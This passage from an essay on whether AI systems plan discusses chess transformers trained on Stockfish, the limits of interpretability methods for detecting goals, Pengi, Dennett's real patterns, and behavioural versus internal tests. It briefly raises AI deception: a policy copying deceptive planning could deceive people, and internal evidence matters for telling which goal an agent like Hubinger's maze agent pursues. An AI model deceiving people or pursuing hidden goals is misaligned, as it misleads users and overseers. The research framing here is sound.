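Planning can also take place before a system acts. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained chess networks to imitate the results of a search without running one. They took positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish 16, an engine that uses search, spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move. This took about 8,864 days of computation and produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning.

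Their largest network has 270 million parameters. Given a position *s* and a move *a*, it assigns a probability to each of 128 ranges of winning chances. If *z<sub>i</sub>* is the winning chance for range *i*, the value of the move is

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *z<sub>i</sub>* *P*(*z<sub>i</sub>* | *s*, *a*),

and the program plays the move with the highest value. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, where a solution meant getting the entire sequence of moves right. Only 1.33% of the starting positions had appeared in training, so it can't have memorised most of the answers.

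The network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess, but only 2299 against bots. Miłosz and colleagues avoid calling such networks grandmasters, partly because nobody has tested them at classical time controls. By 2026 they considered a newer Leela network the strongest that plays without search.

Two fairly similar chess networks have received opposite descriptions. Ruoss and colleagues say that their policy "cannot explicitly plan ahead", while *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) uses the label "long-term planning" for a position in which a Leela network finds a famous king walk played by the grandmaster Nigel Short.

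The network trained on Stockfish's estimates has a weakness that we might expect from a system without a goal state. Its training data gave every forced checkmate a winning chance of 100%, whether it took three moves or thirty. In one game, a smaller version of the network could force mate in three but chose a move that led to mate in five. The network also has no memory of its earlier moves, so it can start on one winning line and then switch to another, which sometimes leads it to draw or lose a won game. Ruoss and colleagues dealt with this by letting Stockfish choose the move when the top five moves all scored above 99%.

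But a network that represented both checkmates could also waver between them, because its training didn't favor the shorter one. The indecision shows that the network doesn't stick to one line from move to move, but it could still look ahead within a single move. Leela's policy network also learned from the results of a search, and Jenner and colleagues found evidence of look-ahead inside it.

Depth might matter if the layers carry out something like a search. Among versions with the same number of parameters, one with two layers solved 54.7% of puzzles and one with 16 layers solved 81.3%. Increasing the depth to 32 layers brought no further gain. This would fit a limited internal search, but deeper networks may just recognise more complicated patterns.

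A real counterexample would be a policy that acts well without representing where its actions lead. Even if a network trained on Stockfish's output were such a policy, it seems more natural to say that Stockfish did the planning and the network learned from it, much as Block credits the lookup table's intelligence to its programmers. The case narrows the criterion to planning that happens while the system acts. It would refute the criterion only if acting as well as a planner counted as planning, which is the point in dispute. A policy that does no planning may still be unsafe, because one trained to copy the results of deceptive planning could deceive people.

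### Goals that the tools miss

A goal may be represented even when researchers look for it and find nothing, as Lindsey and colleagues did in about half of the poems they studied.

A method for detecting plans can miss one at several stages. Nainani and colleagues start with a set of features that recovers at least 60% of the model's original prediction for the next token, so they may never examine a plan carried by the remaining features. They then keep only features that directly promote a later token. This could exclude a feature that represents "rabbit" but works by activating other features in later layers.

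Hanna and Ameisen's search for rhyme features has a similar limit. They counted a feature only if at least seven of the ten tokens that activated it most shared an opening vowel or a final consonant, and they added some conditions on length and variety. They say this rule has fairly high precision but "only moderate recall", meaning that most of the features it finds are correct but it misses a good number. They may therefore have left part of the old rhyme in place when they steered a model away from it. This makes their failure to find much backward planning somewhat less conclusive.

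The goal might also be spread across activations in a way that defeats linear methods. Imagine two activations, *u* and *v*, that can each be 1 or −1. The model plans to write "rabbit" when they match and "habit" when they differ:

| *u* | *v* | Planned ending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | rabbit |
| −1 | −1 | rabbit |
| 1 | −1 | habit |
| −1 | 1 | habit |

If the four combinations are equally common, the average activations are zero for both endings, so subtracting one average from the other gives no direction to steer in. No linear probe can separate the endings perfectly either. Patching would still work, because replacing both activations with those from a "habit" run transfers the plan even if nobody knows the code.

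How much a negative result should count depends on the method's recall *r*, the probability that it detects a plan when there is one. If it never reports a plan that isn't there, then after a negative result

odds of planning = (1 − *r*) × previous odds.

If we initially think planning is as likely as not, a negative result from a method with 50% recall lowers the probability only to 33%, while one from a method with 90% recall lowers it to about 9%. Researchers rarely know their tools' recall. They could estimate it by training models to plan in a known way and checking how often the tools find the plan.

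Tools can miss representations that exist. This weakens negative findings without refuting the criterion, but if defenders of the criterion can blame the tools for every negative result, nothing could count against the claim that planners represent their goals. To avoid this, researchers should say beforehand where they expect the representation to be and what changing it should do. Jacopin's patching of Gemma 2 2B at the line break is a good example to follow because it didn't depend on a feature dictionary.

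### Letting the surroundings guide

In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, David Chapman recalls that several researchers independently realised in 1985 that activity doesn't need plans. The title refers to Pengi, a program that Chapman wrote with Philip Agre to play the arcade game Pengo. The player controls a penguin that kills bees by kicking ice cubes at them. A kicked cube slides in a straight line until something stops it.

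Sometimes no cube is in line with the bee, but the penguin can put one there. In the simplified drawing below, P is the penguin, C is the cube it kicks, S is a cube that stops C, and B is the bee.

```
Before the first kick      Before the second kick
. . . . .                  . . . P .
P C . . S                  . . . C S
. . . . .                  . . . . .
. . . B .                  . . . B .
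```

A conventional planner would list four steps: go to the left of the cube, kick it, go above it and kick it again. It would also have to keep checking that the bee hadn't wandered off. Pengi makes no list. At every moment it looks for arrangements that its designers built it to recognise, and each arrangement suggests an action:

- If a cube next to the penguin is in line with a bee and nothing is in the way, it kicks the cube.
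- If a cube like that is nearby but not next to the penguin, it walks towards the cube.
- If no cube is in line but one could be stopped in line, it goes to that cube so that it can kick it into place.

Pengi may take the same four steps as the planner. But it makes the last kick because the cube is now in line with the bee, and it does not use the fact that this kick completes a longer sequence.

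Rodney Brooks took a similar approach to robots, and in *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991) he reports building mobile robots that operate without supervision in ordinary offices. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, a reply to Brooks, explains the idea with a robot that collects drink cans. Its hand might start to move as soon as its sensors detect that the robot has stopped and a streak of red is in view. With enough of these responses, and fixed rules for which one takes priority, the robot behaves as if it were choosing between goals.

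It is less clear that such systems contain no representations. Kirsh points out that Brooks's robots are full of wires whose signals vary with things in the environment, such as edges. If that is enough for representation, the robots have representations too. Kirsh thinks Brooks is really objecting to symbolic representations that a system can combine and reason with. Brooks later noted that critics often faulted the paper for "advocating absolutely no representation", a remark quoted in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*.

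Pengi tracks whichever bee it is chasing and recognises arrangements that predict what a kick will do. Agre and Chapman reject the claim that their approach doesn't anticipate the future. Pengi may therefore represent the result of its next kick, though not the whole sequence of actions.

Agre and Chapman don't say that Pengi plans. They think the word "planning" should at least imply that there is a plan, and they call "reactive planning" a contradiction in terms. Pengi is therefore a counterexample to the claim that orderly, goal-directed behaviour requires a represented plan, but not to the criterion itself. It does limit what we can infer from behaviour. They also accept that many activities need plans, and that Pengi might need one if the game became harder.

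Kirsh describes how a creature can treat the world as an external memory and look things up when it needs them. For a language model, that world is the text so far. The larger Qwen3 models seem to rhyme this way, looking back at the first line near the end of the second.

Researchers can distinguish such guidance from a stored plan by removing the guidance partway through. If the bee disappeared from view after the first kick, a player with a stored plan could still go above the cube and kick it down the column. Pengi would probably stop, because its central system responds only to its present input. *What's the plan?* reports a similar test, in which Gemma 3 27B kept rhyming when researchers blocked its attention to the last word of the first line.

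### Is successful prediction enough?

Dennett (1991) argues in *Real Patterns* that we can be justified in attributing a goal to a system without finding one inside it. On this view, we can treat people, animals and machines as having beliefs and desires, and predict that they will do what makes sense given those. If the predictions work well enough, the beliefs and desires are real in the sense that matters. Dennett had already discussed systems that can be predicted this way in *Intentional Systems* (1971).

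Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. In principle, someone could arrange the cells to form a computer that plays chess. A machine of roughly this kind might need ten trillion cells, on a screen about three kilometres wide. We could predict its next move by repeatedly applying the rule to every cell. But if we know it's playing chess, we can instead work out which move would be good for White and predict that one. This is riskier, because the program may play badly, but it takes far less work.

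For Dennett, a pattern in data is real if the data has a description shorter than a list of every item. Attributing goals to a system often provides such a description of its behavior. The system doesn't have to contain an explicit statement of the rules it follows, any more than a bird's wing has to contain the principles of aerodynamics.

There is a strong case for applying Dennett's view to Leela. An opponent who assumes that Leela is trying to win can anticipate many of its moves without knowing anything about attention heads. Researchers still find it much harder to predict its moves from its activations.

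An internalist can accept all of this and still distinguish having a goal from planning. Predictive success may justify saying that Leela has a goal, but whether a system *planned* depends on what it worked out before it acted. Suppressing "rabbit" at the line break can test this in a way that reading the finished couplet can't, because the suppression should change a planner's line but not an improviser's. If we include the results of such experiments in the data, the shortest description may well mention a plan, even by Dennett's standard.

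Dennett goes further and argues that two interpretations of a person can be equally good overall yet disagree about important cases, with no deeper fact to settle which is right. Examining what happens just before the person acts might favour one of them, but Dennett regards this as moving to a different level of description. Researchers often have good reason to change levels. For example, attributing to Leela a desire to win doesn't tell us when its preference for safety will lead it to reject a winning sacrifice.

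Millhouse (2021) offers a standard that suits the internalist better. A physical system has a pattern, Millhouse proposes, to the extent that a short program can translate the system's states into that pattern. Bush and colleagues' simplest Sokoban probe would meet this standard much better than an interpretation that needed a separate rule for every board. Millhouse was writing about beliefs and desires, not network activations, but extending the proposal to them would give researchers a principled reason to distrust complicated probes.

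### Judging plans by their results

A more practical objection is that we should judge a system by whether it makes correct plans and can still plan well on unfamiliar problems. If it can, what its activations represent may not matter.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested this kind of transfer. They removed positions with extra pieces from pawn promotion, such as three white queens, and positions with two bishops on squares of the same colour, then trained a 270-million-parameter network to copy Stockfish's moves. They tested the network on these kinds of position and on stranger ones. Chess960 is a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row.

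| Positions | Legal moves (%) | Stockfish's first choice (%) | Whole puzzle solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100 | 70.5 | 58.8 |
| Puzzles with the unfamiliar sets of pieces | 99.6 | 67.7 | 54.7 |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5 | 22.7 | No test |
| Artificial boards with 3 to 15 white knights | 90.2 | 2.0 | No test |

The network did almost as well on the unfamiliar puzzles as on ordinary ones. Its low score in Chess960 is partly due to the number of good opening moves, since 88.8% of its choices were among Stockfish's top ten. On the boards full of knights, only 13.8% of its choices were. In complete games of Chess960, the network was weaker than engines that search.

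These results help people decide where to trust the network, and they are evidence against memorised answers. But rules of thumb can also transfer to new puzzles, so success on them doesn't show that the network plans. The network made an illegal move on almost one in ten of the strangest boards, which suggests that it had trouble with the board itself, so its failures there don't rule out planning.

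An overall score can also hide changes in how far ahead a system looks. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a Leela network through self-play without anything to keep its choices varied, it got better at short checkmates, but its typical probability of completing a mate in five fell to 7% of its original value. Tests of planning should therefore report results separately for short and long plans.

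The practical view is right that people who only need a working plan can judge it without knowing whether the system represents its goal. Representing a goal doesn't make a plan correct, and a network can represent a route that doesn't reach the goal. Internal evidence matters more to people who need to know which goal is being pursued by a system such as Hubinger and colleagues' agent in the mazes with red doors.

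### Combining the evidence

Behavioural tests can cover thousands of problems and don't require access to a model's activations. Internal tests can separate processes that produce the same behaviour. The two rule out different explanations:

| Result | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The system solves problems unlike those it trained on | A table of stored answers | Rules of thumb or a policy learned from a planner |
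| It continues towards the goal after researchers hide a cue | Dependence on that cue alone | Other cues, or a fixed habit |
| Editing its written plan changes its steps to match | A written plan that has no effect | A second plan that it hasn't written down |
| Changing a represented goal changes the ending and makes the earlier steps suit it | A representation that has no effect on the steps | Whether the system normally forms that goal, or compares it with others |
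| Replacing everything at one position has no effect | A plan that depends on that position alone | A plan stored elsewhere or in several places |

The most informative cases are those where behavioral and internal evidence seem to conflict. If a system does well on long, unfamiliar problems but researchers can't find a represented goal, they should check whether it is relying on its own notes or on cues in the problem, then measure how often their tools detect a known plan. If neither check explains the result, a policy learned from past planning becomes the more likely explanation. If a system represents a good plan but performs badly, researchers should look for something that overrides the plan, as Sandmann and colleagues did with Leela.
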